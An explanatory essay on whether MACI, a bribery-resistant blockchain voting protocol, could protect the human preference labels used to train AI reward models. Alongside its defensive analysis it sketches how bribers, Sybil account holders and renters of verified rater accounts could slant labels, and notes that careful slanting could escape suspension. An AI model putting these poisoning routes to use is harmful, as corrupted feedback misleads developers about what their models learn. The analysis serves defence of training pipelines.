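# Private, bribery-resistant voting (MACI) and the collection of human feedback for training AI models

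## Rater feedback, reward models and the secret ballot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI) is a blockchain voting protocol that hides how each person voted but still lets anyone check the count. The two developed separately, but both combine many people's choices into one result, which someone may try to influence by buying, forcing or faking those choices. The secret ballot has partly protected elections from this since the nineteenth century, and MACI applies a similar idea to digital voting. No published system appears to use MACI for the feedback that trains AI models, so how the two would fit together has to be inferred from how each works.

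### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Developers use RLHF for goals that are hard to write as rules. For example, no simple test can distinguish a tactful answer from a clumsy one, whereas a program can check whether code runs. The basic pipeline described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) starts with a language model that can already follow a user's questions, then runs roughly as follows.

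1. The developer takes a prompt, for example a tenant's question about a deposit that the landlord has kept, and generates two answers to it with the language model.
2. A rater reads both answers and picks the better one. Raters (also "labelers" or "annotators") are people who judge AI outputs for training, and the record of one such pick is a preference label.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on a large collection of these labels. Its output is a single number for each answer, and the number should come out higher for answers that raters would pick.
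4. The language model produces fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy.

By the fourth step, the reward model stands in for the raters and scores many answers that no rater will read. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use methods such as direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model on the labels themselves, so the labels still determine what the model learns.

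The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Raters should pick A about 73 times in 100. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73.

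Training runs the formula in the other direction. The developer already has the choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable, which in practice means minimising −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer) over all the labels. If 100 raters judge the pair above and 73 choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1. Now let a briber persuade ten of those 73 to switch. The split becomes 63 to 37, and the best-fitting gap drops to the logarithm of 63/37, about 0.53. A tenth of the labels has removed nearly half of A's lead. (This is arithmetic about the formula, not a forecast for any real model. In real datasets many pairs get a single label, and a reward model carries what it learns on one prompt over to similar ones.)

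The formula also hides an assumption. *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF methods assume all raters' choices reflect one true reward function, with only random noise added. When raters want different things, fitting one set of scores to all of them aggregates their preferences in an opaque way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the result to a hidden social welfare function, a rule that weighs some people's wishes against other people's. The same survey adds that such a rule can give people a reason to misreport what they prefer. Preference labels are much like ballots in this respect, since voters can also have a reason to misreport their preferences.

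### Who supplies the labels in 2026

Paid contractors are the most visible source of human feedback. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day, or roughly $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Specialists can earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys to teach and grade models. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, increased its annualized revenue from AI training from $5–10 million to nearly $1 billion in a year, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. These sums cover several kinds of work, not just preference labelling. Hired workers do still label preferences for frontier models.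 Anthropic's system card for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers it engages through data work platforms.

Product users are a second possible source. A person who presses a thumbs-up button in a chatbot, or chooses between two of its answers, produces something very close to a preference label without a contract or wage. Public panels can contribute too, though they are better suited to helping choose the principles a model should follow.

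The fourth source is other AI models. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a model compares the answers. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, the developer gives a feedback model a prompt, some of the principles and two answers marked A and B, then records the model's probability of outputting each letter. These probabilities replace a rater's choice in the reward model's training data.

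Outsiders cannot easily tell how much AI training still depends on people. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documentation of six model families from five companies, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It finds a growing reliance on model-generated data and few details about how companies select and train annotators. Recent documents often do not mention the collection of human feedback at all.

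In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, an open project, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs and trained their reward models on 26 million of them. People took part only in the first stage, which covered about one million pairs. Human annotators produced a set of "gold" labels under a strict protocol. They could consult search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final judgement themselves. Language models labelled the rest of that stage, using similar gold pairs as examples. The second, much larger stage used no human annotation. Even so, when the team removed parts of the process one at a time, human annotation proved important.

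This division of labour gives a false human label more influence than its share of the data would suggest. When the reward model disagreed with a gold label, the Skywork pipeline retrieved up to eight similar pairs and sent them to the language models for labelling. A corrupt gold label that got past the annotation protocol could therefore influence the machine labels on similar pairs. A developer who replaces most raters with AI judges has fewer people to protect, but a briber gains more by corrupting each one.

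The work left to raters has also changed. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a larger process that now includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking the answer, as in mathematics or coding. There is no reason to bribe a rater when a program can check the answer. Human preference still guides training on style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, where dishonest labels are also hardest to catch.

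### Four threats, and two things that resemble them

The simplest threat is a Sybil attack, in which one party acts through many accounts that pass for different people. Someone with forty rater profiles can submit the same slanted answer forty times without anyone's cooperation. People trade accounts on real labelling platforms, which makes this kind of attack more plausible.

Bribery involves a second person, who pays a rater to answer in a given way. For example, a supplement company might offer five dollars for each label that favours an answer recommending its pills. An identity check won't detect this, because the rater is real, qualified and properly registered.

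A coercer uses a threat instead of a payment. A team leader at a labelling firm might order raters to prefer answers that flatter the local government, ask for screenshots as proof, and leave anyone who refuses off the next project. Raters who depend on that team leader for income would find it hard to refuse.

Raters collude when they coordinate their answers against the purpose of the process, which they can do without an outsider. For example, raters in a group chat could agree to always pick the longer answer, because this is quicker than reading both and makes their labels match. If the platform treats agreement between raters as a sign of quality, their scores go up.

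These all differ from honest mistakes, such as misreading instructions, clicking the wrong button or, in an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewarding a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. They also differ from honest disagreement, which is common. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that better training and clearer guidelines can reduce errors, but that disagreement from real ambiguity or differing values will remain, and should. They cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for less than a quarter of those cases, so over a fifth of all examples contained disagreement that was not purely error.

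Manipulation is hard to detect because a single bribed label looks exactly like a minority opinion. A developer who discards every rater who disagrees with the majority loses honest dissenters along with bribed ones, and keeps any colluding group large enough to be the majority. This is a reason to make manipulation unprofitable in the first place, as elections came to do.

### Why elections hide votes

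Before the modern secret ballot, each political party could print its own ballots, and bystanders could tell how someone meant to vote from the ballot's size and style. The Australian colonies ended this in 1856. They made all ballots identical, and voters marked them alone in a booth and dropped them in a box (Keeler and Smyth, 2026, *Secrecy and Verifiability*). Britain, the United States and other democracies later adopted the system.

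A secret ballot gives a vote buyer little reason to pay, because the buyer cannot check how the seller voted. A buyer who offers $20 a vote and can see the ballot can withhold the money until the seller has voted as agreed. If the ballot is hidden, the seller can take the $20 and vote as before without consequence. Suppose that only one seller in ten votes as agreed and would otherwise have voted differently. Each changed vote then costs the buyer $200. Some bribery may survive at that price, since some people do keep their word. Secrecy also weakens threats, because an employer cannot punish people for votes it cannot see.

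Secrecy helps much less against the other two threats. The man with forty accounts doesn't need to prove to himself what he submitted. Colluders who all want the same outcome can trust one another without checking, but a group held together by side payments has the same problem as a briber, because it can't verify that its members did what they were paid to do.

Ballot secrecy also has to be compulsory. If voters can choose to reveal their ballots, they can sell their votes, and a threatened voter can no longer claim to have no evidence to show. The first of two properties that designers of electronic voting look for is therefore receipt-freeness, which means that voters cannot prove to anyone else how they voted, even if they want to.

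Encryption alone does not stop voters from proving how they voted. Keeler and Smyth give a toy example in which a voter encrypts a vote for candidate 2 using the election's public key and a random number, 3. The result is the pair (10, 12), which goes onto a public board. With realistically large numbers, nobody without the private key could read the vote from that pair. But the voter knows the random number and can use it as a receipt. A buyer who is told the vote and the random number can repeat the calculation and check the result against the board.

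Coercion resistance is a stronger property than receipt-freeness. It means voters can evade, without detection, a coercer who gives orders during voting or demands their credentials. A receipt-free system can still lack it, for example if a coercer can take a voter's password and vote in their place. The exact definition remains contested. Keeler and Smyth mention a survey that judged three of four prominent formal definitions unsuitable. When a voting product advertises coercion resistance, it helps to know which definition its makers are using.

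When votes are hidden, outsiders can't add up the ballots themselves, so they need another way to check the count. Cryptographers address this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Helios, an open-source voting system, uses them for both the ballots and the total. Each ballot is a row of encrypted entries, one for nearly every candidate, and comes with a proof that every entry is 0 or 1, without disclosing which. Without this proof, a voter could encrypt a 50 and have their vote counted fifty times. After the vote, the tallier combines the encrypted ballots, decrypts only the total, and publishes a proof of correct decryption that anyone can check.

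Such a proof guarantees that the count is correct, so voters don't have to trust the tallier to count honestly. They still have to trust the tallier to keep their votes secret, because a tallier who holds the private key could privately decrypt individual ballots. MACI accepts a similar compromise, but also lets voters cancel a vote they have shown to a briber.

Unlike voters, who cast occasional ballots that nobody pays for or grades, raters label all day for a wage. Their employer wants to know which of them were careless, and training the reward model requires knowing which answer won on which prompt. At first sight, a label that a briber cannot check is also one that the employer cannot check. The case for private voting in RLHF depends on whether a system can keep bribers from checking labels while still giving the employer enough information to pay honest raters and train a model.

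## One person, one rater account

MACI counts votes by key, so an accurate result requires an accurate list of keys. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, first proposed the protocol in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* (2019). His design starts with a public registry that lists one key for each participant, who signs votes with a matching private key. Anyone who helps to admit a key should verify that the account belongs to a legitimate participant, such as a unique human or a member of some community, and that the account holder personally controls the key and could print it out. MACI does not make these checks itself. Its documentation presumes an identity system in which each legitimate member controls one unique key.

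Like any secret ballot, MACI does not stop one person from using many accounts just by hiding the votes. If one person holds 40 of the 100 keys in a poll of raters, that person controls 40% of the vote, and the coordinator, who decrypts and counts the votes, can still publish a valid proof of the count. Secrecy also makes this harder to notice, because only the coordinator can see 40 accounts voting the same way, while anyone could see it on a public board.

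Buterin made the same point in the discussion below his post, writing that without unique-identity verification, someone can gather many identities and collude with themselves. A commenter there thought the proposal treated this problem too lightly, and doubted that anyone could enforce personal control of a key online, where the key is often the best evidence of who a person is.

### Why tests and vouching are not enough

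In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) named this kind of fraud and examined whether a network of strangers can prevent it without a central authority. The strangers in his model are computers that know one another only through messages. Honest computers present one identity each, but a dishonest one may present many. A computer can try to detect this by testing each identity directly or by letting identities it has already accepted vouch for new ones.

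A direct test requires something scarce, such as computing power. A computer can set a puzzle that takes several minutes to solve and accept only identities that answer in time. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest machine the network is meant to admit can solve ten puzzles at once and pass as ten identities. This limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and create any number of false identities.

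Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a newcomer needs q vouchers, any q dishonest participants can vouch for as many invented identities as they like. If the honest participants don't coordinate when they test newcomers, a lone attacker with a weak computer can also split them into groups of q and present a different identity to each group at a different time. Each group tests the identity it is shown, accepts it and vouches for it. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, the attacker gets 100 identities.

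Douceur concludes that a system without an authority would need participants with nearly identical resources, tests that everyone runs at the same moment, and more participants vouching for each newcomer than there are dishonest participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic at scale. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* therefore describes trusted certification as the only approach that could completely eliminate Sybil attacks. It adds that the certifying authority must still ensure that each person gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for this.

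The result applies fairly directly to raters. A labelling platform's entrance exam is a resource test, because passing it takes skill and time. But platforms recruit continuously, so one capable person can take the exam on Monday under one name and on Tuesday under another. The exam keeps out people who cannot do the work, but to detect someone who has already joined, a platform needs an outside authority. In practice, platforms usually rely on government identity documents.

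### The market in rater accounts

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how people get around these document checks. Much of it concerns Outlier, a platform owned by the data-labelling company Scale AI. New workers give Outlier their name, address, phone number, ID and tax information. Outlier sets pay according to local custom, so a European or American account can earn far more than an Indian or Kenyan one for the same work. This difference created a market on Facebook and WhatsApp for Outlier accounts.

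An undercover reporter with a Spanish phone number joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan number, "Felix", asked for the reporter's personal details and started opening an Outlier account in the reporter's name. Felix used a residential proxy, a service that made his internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home in Spain. Outlier's text message arrived on the Spanish phone, and the reporter stopped when the system requested a photo ID. Felix said he got ten false accounts a day ready for work.

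The reporter fared worse when trying to buy a finished account. A seller took $70, then another $30 for a "fraud extension", and then demanded $50 more. The reporter refused and never received an account. Advertised prices are therefore weak evidence of what a working account costs, since some sellers may have no account to sell.

Rentals look more dependable. In another test, the reporters posed as a Romanian account owner and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people from Kenya responded. One said the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%, and showed the reporters the account he had used the previous week. Another claimed to manage a team of workers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. A man in India offered access to an Indian account for $25, though few people buy such accounts because the work on them pays little.

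Business Insider reporters found at least 100 Facebook groups illicitly selling access to real and fake AI training accounts, according to a passage quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. People also use Facebook groups to buy, sell and rent accounts for driving and delivery apps. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* counted 58 such groups, then found 22 more through one administrator's network. The number of groups is a poor guide to how many accounts change hands.

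AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. The company did not answer directly. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification, that it also uses "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection", and that it promptly investigates flagged accounts and deactivates them where necessary. The forty blocked accounts suggest that some of these measures work, as does a comment from an American student working for Outlier in Germany, who told the reporters that the company had started banning significantly more people.

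AlgorithmWatch found people who wanted wages and people who wanted to cheat those workers, but nobody trying to steer a model's behaviour. Someone who did want to steer a model could use the same market, and might not have to pay. They could answer the advertisements as a worker, label through other people's accounts and collect 40% or 50% of the earnings. One of the Kenyan workers said accounts get suspended because of poor work, so an attacker who labelled carefully and slanted only the answers that mattered might avoid suspension for a long time.

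A verified person can also have an AI do the judging. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that multiple contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the work. An identity check cannot detect this, since the verified person is still the one using the account.

### Ratings with no identity check

A 2026 study of ratings for AI agents gives some idea of what happens when anyone can open as many accounts as they like. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents on a blockchain and recording feedback about them. Its only rule against self-promotion bars an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it. An owner can get around this by sending a little money to a new wallet and rating from there.

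Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all the feedback on three blockchains from the standard's launch until 13 May 2026. To find Sybils, they traced which address first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source. They then removed the flagged feedback and examined the rest.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
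|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Scored feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged reviewers had written nearly all the feedback. Removing their reviews left more than three-quarters of the rated agents with no feedback from which to calculate a score. A developer who discovered a Sybil attack on a set of preference labels could face the same problem, because deleting the false labels would not recover honest opinions that were never collected.

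Shared funding is circumstantial evidence, because two strangers can have a common funder without working together. Xiong and colleagues also looked at behaviour, and found that accounts in the largest groups moved through long queues of agents, reusing the same scores and tags. This is more consistent with automation than with independent reviews. The percentages should not be applied to paid raters, because ERC-8004 reviewers needed no document, exam or employer. They are more relevant to a developer who wants to open a feedback poll to anyone with a crypto wallet.

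### Proving that a rater is real and new

Document checks are the most common remedy. They can stop a person from registering twice with the same passport if the platform compares new documents with old ones. They can't stop an applicant from using another person's genuine passport with that person's help, as Felix was attempting to do. They also give the platform a record linking every label to a legal name. Such data collection has become contentious in Europe. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints there about Outlier's checks and tracking. Scale AI rejects the complaints.

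Biometric systems identify people by physical traits instead of documents. World ID, from a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises to provide proof of personhood, which means showing that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the system. It had 18 million users when version 4.0 launched in 2026, according to a company executive in Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. People cannot easily change their irises, so an iris scan is a stronger barrier than a document check to one person registering many times.

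People can still sell a verified ID. In 2023 a Chinese publication reported that merchants in Cambodia were offering iris scans for under $30. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* notes that the report did not establish whether the scans were genuine or had worked for registration. The project, then called Worldcoin, said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud. According to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*, the project's main concern was people selling IDs that had already passed verification. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* summarises a later criticism by the blockchain investigator ZachXBT that a black market in verified accounts had weakened the project's original goal.

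In Proof of Humanity, a smaller system on Ethereum, applicants upload a video of themselves, and an approved member has to vouch for them. For a set period, others can challenge the application on the grounds that the applicant is not human or already has an account. Vouching has the weakness that Douceur described, but here outsiders can also inspect the video and object.

Passport-based credentials offer more privacy. *Anonymous credentials* (2026), a primer on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains the idea using a driver's licence digitally signed by the state. The holder's device produces a zero-knowledge proof that it has a licence with a valid signature and that the fields on it meet certain conditions, such as an age above 25, without sharing the licence itself. A rater could use a passport in the same way to prove their nationality without giving a name.

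In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed the broader term "personhood credentials" for such systems. An issuer, perhaps a government, gives each person at most one credential, and the person uses it under a different pseudonym with each service. The issuer may use documents, biometrics or both to decide who qualifies.

### One anonymous vote per person

If a proof reveals nothing about its sender, a website cannot tell whether two proofs came from two people or from the same person. The website can detect repeats with a nullifier, a number that stays the same each time a person acts in the same poll but cannot be traced to that person.

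Semaphore, a protocol for anonymous group membership on Ethereum, uses nullifiers. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (Gangemi and Manzano Kharman, 2023) combines it with Proof of Humanity and MACI to let paid judges settle disputes. Semaphore relies on a hash function, H, which always turns the same input into the same random-looking output and is practically impossible to reverse. In a poll of raters, the process would work as follows.

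1. The rater passes the identity check, for example by joining Proof of Humanity.
2. The rater's device picks two random numbers, IdTrapdoor and IdNullifier, and keeps them secret. It computes IdSecret = H(IdTrapdoor ‖ IdNullifier), where ‖ means placing one value after the other, and then the public key H(IdSecret). The group's public list gains this key.
3. The organiser gives the poll a public number, ExtNullifier.
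4. To vote, the device computes Nullifier = H(IdNullifier ‖ ExtNullifier). It sends the vote and the nullifier with a zero-knowledge proof that the sender's secrets match one of the keys on the list, and that the nullifier comes from those same secrets. The proof does not reveal which key.
5. A program on the blockchain checks the proof and compares the nullifier with those it has already received. If the nullifier is new, the program accepts the vote. If not, the same person has voted before, and it rejects the vote.

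The next poll has a different ExtNullifier, so the same rater produces a different nullifier, and observers cannot connect the two votes. A developer could also give every pair of answers its own ExtNullifier, so that each person could label each pair only once and nobody could assemble a rater's labels into a profile. No published labelling system appears to do this.

Semaphore does not prevent bribery on its own. If the votes are readable, a voter can reveal IdNullifier to a briber, who recomputes the nullifier and finds the matching vote. Gangemi and Manzano Kharman therefore also have judges register their public keys with MACI. Semaphore and Proof of Humanity limit each person to one key. MACI encrypts the votes and lets judges replace their keys, which makes it difficult to prove how someone voted.

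### When the verified person rents out the account

All of these systems check a person at registration, but the person can rent out the account afterwards. A Canadian with a genuine passport and no other account can pass every check described above, including iris scans, and then let someone in Nairobi do the work for half the pay. The nullifier will still be valid, because it depends on the secrets and not on who uses them.

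Anonymity can make account rentals harder to catch. Websites often detect shared logins by noticing that one user appears too often or from unlikely places. Green's primer explains that anonymous credentials prevent such checks because every use looks the same. Outlier's behavioural signals are similar checks, and they seem to be why one account manager lost forty accounts. A platform that switched to anonymous credentials would lose some of its best evidence against renters.

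The primer lists three ways to limit copied credentials. An issuer can restrict how many times each credential works, revoke it after bad behaviour, or tie it to the security chip in a phone. The chip makes copying difficult, but one cheap phone model with a weak chip can undermine the whole system. An owner can also rent out an account without copying anything, by keeping the phone and approving each login while the other person works remotely.

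A usage limit would at least keep a whole team from working through one account. *ZK API Usage Credits* describes a strict version called a rate-limit nullifier. Users who stay within the limit remain anonymous, but the scheme's mathematics reveals the secret key of anyone who exceeds it, and the system can then take money that person has staked. With a limit of 200 labels a day, a rented account could do about one person's work, though that person might not be the one who registered.

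Checks that recur during the work are the most relevant to account rentals. World ID now offers face authentication and session management, which confirms that the same verified person is present throughout an interaction, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication*. If a labelling platform asked for a face scan at random every half hour, the Canadian owner would have to stay near the phone all day. Many people who rent out accounts for effortless income would probably stop. But an owner willing to do that could still pass the scans while somebody else chose the answers. The checks would also expose honest raters to the kind of monitoring that the anonymous credential was meant to avoid.

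### A deposit that others can steal

In Buterin's proposal, each participant puts down a deposit to discourage them from handing over their private key. Anyone who has that key can use it to sign their own address, publish the signature and take the deposit, and the registry then removes the participant's account. A rater who gives the key to a briber or to someone renting the account therefore also lets them take the deposit.

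A buyer does not even get secure control of the vote. The seller still has a copy of the key, and either of them can send the message that replaces it with a new one. Buterin puts the buyer's chance of winning this race at 50%. (He also concedes that keys locked in trusted hardware can defeat the scheme.)

The deposit should work best when an account's owner and tenant are strangers. AlgorithmWatch's reporter paid $100 to a man who delivered nothing, and few people would trust someone like that with a key that unlocks $500. The deposit should work much less well in a lasting arrangement. Suppose an account earns $400 a week and the tenant keeps half. A tenant who steals a $500 deposit gives up $200 a week and is worse off by the third week. Family members who share an account have even less reason to fear theft.

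An account's owner could also avoid the risk completely by keeping the key and signing whatever answers the tenant sends. The deposit protects against giving away a key, but labour platforms also need to know who comes up with the answers.

Raters may also be unable to afford a deposit. Gangemi and Manzano Kharman don't require their judges to stake money, because not everyone can afford it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, describes low wages, unpaid training and waiting for work. Even for Mercor's contractors, who are paid an average of roughly $130 a day, a $500 deposit is nearly four days' pay. A platform could hold back 5% of wages instead, but collecting $500 would take about 77 working days, and the deterrent would be weak for most of that time. If the platform paid the deposit itself, the rater would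 have little reason to protect it.

A commenter on Buterin's post raised a further problem with returning the deposit. If a voter openly withdraws it after the poll with the same key they registered, a briber can take this as evidence that the voter never changed keys, and so that the vote they showed the briber was probably the one that counted. A working design would have to hide which key makes the withdrawal.

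The threat of losing future earnings may be a better deterrent, because it applies even to raters without savings. In Gangemi and Manzano Kharman's design, the system expels judges whose reputation falls too low, and Proof of Humanity prevents them from returning under another name. They also argue that judges who sell their keys give up their place in every later vote. By contrast, the manager with forty blocked accounts was already asking for more work. A permanent ban would deter him more than another blocked account, but it would make mistakes much more serious. If many platforms shared one identity system, a false accusation could shut an honest rater out of the occupation.

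### Objections to one identity per person

In June 2025 Buterin argued that strict one-per-person identity systems carry risks even when zero-knowledge proofs hide people's names. Many people keep several separate accounts on one service, and limiting them to one would reduce their privacy. A government or employer could also force people to reveal the secret behind their credential. Some people have no passport while others have two, and biometric scans work less well for some people.

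Semaphore's formula would let a team leader coerce a rater whose IdNullifier they obtain. The leader can combine this secret with the public number of every past poll to compute all the rater's nullifiers and find each anonymous vote. Replacing the secret afterwards does not hide the old votes. MACI protects voters by making keys easy to replace, but an identity system has to make replacement difficult, or people could register twice.

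Buterin's alternative is plural identity, in which people can prove who they are through many sources and no single issuer dominates. He accepts that voting requires some limit on how many identities a person can hold. Ideally, he suggests, getting N identities should take N² units of effort or money. If one identity costs $5, two cost $20, which someone who needs a second one can afford, and forty cost $8,000, compared with $200 at a flat price of $5 each.

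McMullen, in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, agrees with him that encryption cannot fix coercion that comes from a system's architecture, and that a single fixed identity becomes dangerous once it is mandatory. McMullen runs Billions.Network, an identity company, and so has a commercial interest in the question. IPTF, an Ethereum group working on privacy, develops the idea more practically in *Resilient plural identity*. Strong evidence such as a passport is costly to obtain and brings legal obligations for whoever accepts it, while weak evidence such as an email address is cheap but easy to forge in bulk. The group recommends combining them, as Human Passport (formerly Gitcoin Passport) already does by adding up many weak signals into one score for funding rounds.

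Some of Buterin's objections are weaker for paid raters. Their employer usually needs a legal name for tax purposes, and few of them have a good reason to hold two accounts on one platform. Coercion is still a danger, and may be a greater one for them than for most voters, because the person demanding the secret could be the one who assigns their work. Plural identity seems better suited to public polls about how a model should behave, where participants are unpaid and may want to stay anonymous. But it would make extra votes harder to get without preventing them, so MACI's count would no longer guarantee one vote per person.

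## How a MACI vote works

Even if the list has only one key per person, MACI has to stop voters from proving how they voted, and encryption alone cannot do that. Buterin's solution was to let voters secretly cancel a vote, so that a vote shown to a briber is poor evidence of the vote that counts.

### The 2019 protocol

In *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, each participant has a number i, a public key K_i on the registry and a matching private key k_i. The coordinator, whom Buterin called the operator, also has a key pair, with public key K_ω. Anyone can encrypt a message with K_ω, but only the coordinator can decrypt it.

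1. The coordinator starts with a list that gives each participant's registered key and a blank space for their vote. Anyone can reproduce this starting list from the registry.
2. While the poll is open, participants post encrypted messages to a smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain. The blockchain fixes the order of the messages, and nobody can delete one.
3. The coordinator decrypts the messages in that order and checks each signature against the key that the list currently shows for that participant. If the signature matches, the coordinator updates the participant's vote or key. If it doesn't, or if the message makes no sense, the coordinator skips it.
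4. After the poll closes, the coordinator publishes the result with a zk-SNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that is quick to check. It proves that applying these rules to the posted messages gives the published result.

Participants can send an action, such as a vote, or a key change:

Action: enc((i, sign(action, k_i)), K_ω)

Key change: enc((i, sign(NewK_i, k_i)), K_ω)

Here sign(x, k) means x signed with the private key k, and enc(y, K) means y encrypted with the public key K. To vote, Alice signs her choice with her current private key, adds her number and encrypts the result for the coordinator. To change her key, she signs a new public key instead of a choice. Because her number is encrypted too, onlookers cannot tell whose message it is. Her software also adds a random value, called a salt, so that identical votes look different once encrypted.

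Buterin left the counting rule open. It can be any function that takes one action from each participant and returns a result, such as the most popular action.

### How Alice deceives a briber

Suppose Alice is participant 7 in a poll on whether answer A or answer B is better. She prefers B, but a briber has offered her $20 to vote for A. She registered with the key K1 and has since created a second key pair, K2 and k2, without telling anyone. She posts three messages.

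| Message | Contents | Signed with | Alice's entry on the coordinator's list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | Key K1, no vote |
| 1 | Change key to K2 | k1 | Key K2, no vote |
| 2 | Vote B | k2 | Key K2, vote B |
| 3 | Vote A | k1 | No change, because the signature does not match K2 |

Alice then gives the briber the contents of message 3 and its salt. He encrypts them with the coordinator's public key and gets exactly the message that is on the blockchain. He can also check the signature against K1, the key that the registry lists for her. Both checks succeed even though the vote is void.

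To discover this, the briber would have to know that message 1 changed Alice's key. He can see message 1, but he can't decrypt it or tell that it belongs to her. Charbonnet's *A Technical Introduction to MACI 1.0* explains that voters can post from any blockchain address. Alice should use different addresses, because if all three messages came from one address, the briber would ask her to open the other two.

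An honest seller can't reassure him either. If Bob takes the $20 and really votes for A, he can open one message with a valid signature, which is exactly what Alice did. He has no way to prove that he never sent an earlier key change. (This assumes that he could have sent one. Nothing comes before the first message in a poll, so Buterin suggested that voting software could change everyone's key automatically at the start.)

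The published result usually doesn't help the briber, although he would know he had been cheated if nobody had voted for A. The proof could have exposed Alice, because the current software processes messages in batches and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the updated list after each batch. If a batch contained only her void vote, an unchanged fingerprint would show that the vote was void. According to MACI's documentation, each fingerprint therefore includes a new random number, so it changes even when every message in the batch is invalid.

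Commenters on Buterin's post suggested simpler designs. In one, each voter would agree on a secret key with the coordinator and encrypt votes with it, so a briber without the key could not repeat the encryption. But a dishonest coordinator could reject a vote by claiming the voter had used the wrong key, and outsiders could not tell who was lying. Recording the agreed key on the blockchain in a form the voter could check would settle the dispute, but it would also let voters prove how they voted. In another design, voters would reveal their keys after the poll so that everyone could count the votes. Buterin replied that a briber could wait for the keys to be revealed and then check how people had voted.

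### The current software reads messages backwards

The example above works under the 2019 rules but not with the software developers have built since. After a poll closes, the coordinator now processes messages in reverse order, starting with the last one posted, as MACI's page on key changes explains. The documentation for version 3, the current version, describes the same order.

Each message also carries a sequence number, and the first message the coordinator accepts from any voter must be number 1. A briber who knew the rules would insist on seeing that number. If message 3 carries sequence number 1, the coordinator reads it while Alice's entry still shows K1, accepts the signature and records a vote for A. Her vote for B then fails because k2 does not match K1, so the vote the briber paid for is the one that counts. Charbonnet's introduction illustrates key changes with a similar story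 that uses the older order, so a voter who copied it today could make this mistake.

The developers reversed the order because the original order made bribery easy. A briber could ask Alice to sign up and immediately change her key to one he controlled. He could then vote with that key, and the coordinator would ignore anything she later signed with k1. With the order reversed, Alice can post a final vote signed with k1, and the coordinator will read it before the key change.

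To deceive the briber under the current rules, Alice has to obey him first and change her vote later. She needs only two messages to do this, because the software puts both a vote and a public key into every message.

| Posted | Contents | Signed with | Read by the coordinator | Alice's entry afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vote A, keep key K1 | k1 | Second | No change, because the signature does not match K2 |
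| 2 | Vote B, change key to K2 | k1 | First | Key K2, vote B |

She opens message 1 for the briber, collects her $20 and posts message 2 from another address. He now has to worry about messages she might send later rather than ones she sent earlier. A vote she opens on the first day of the poll is therefore weaker evidence than one she opens a minute before the end.

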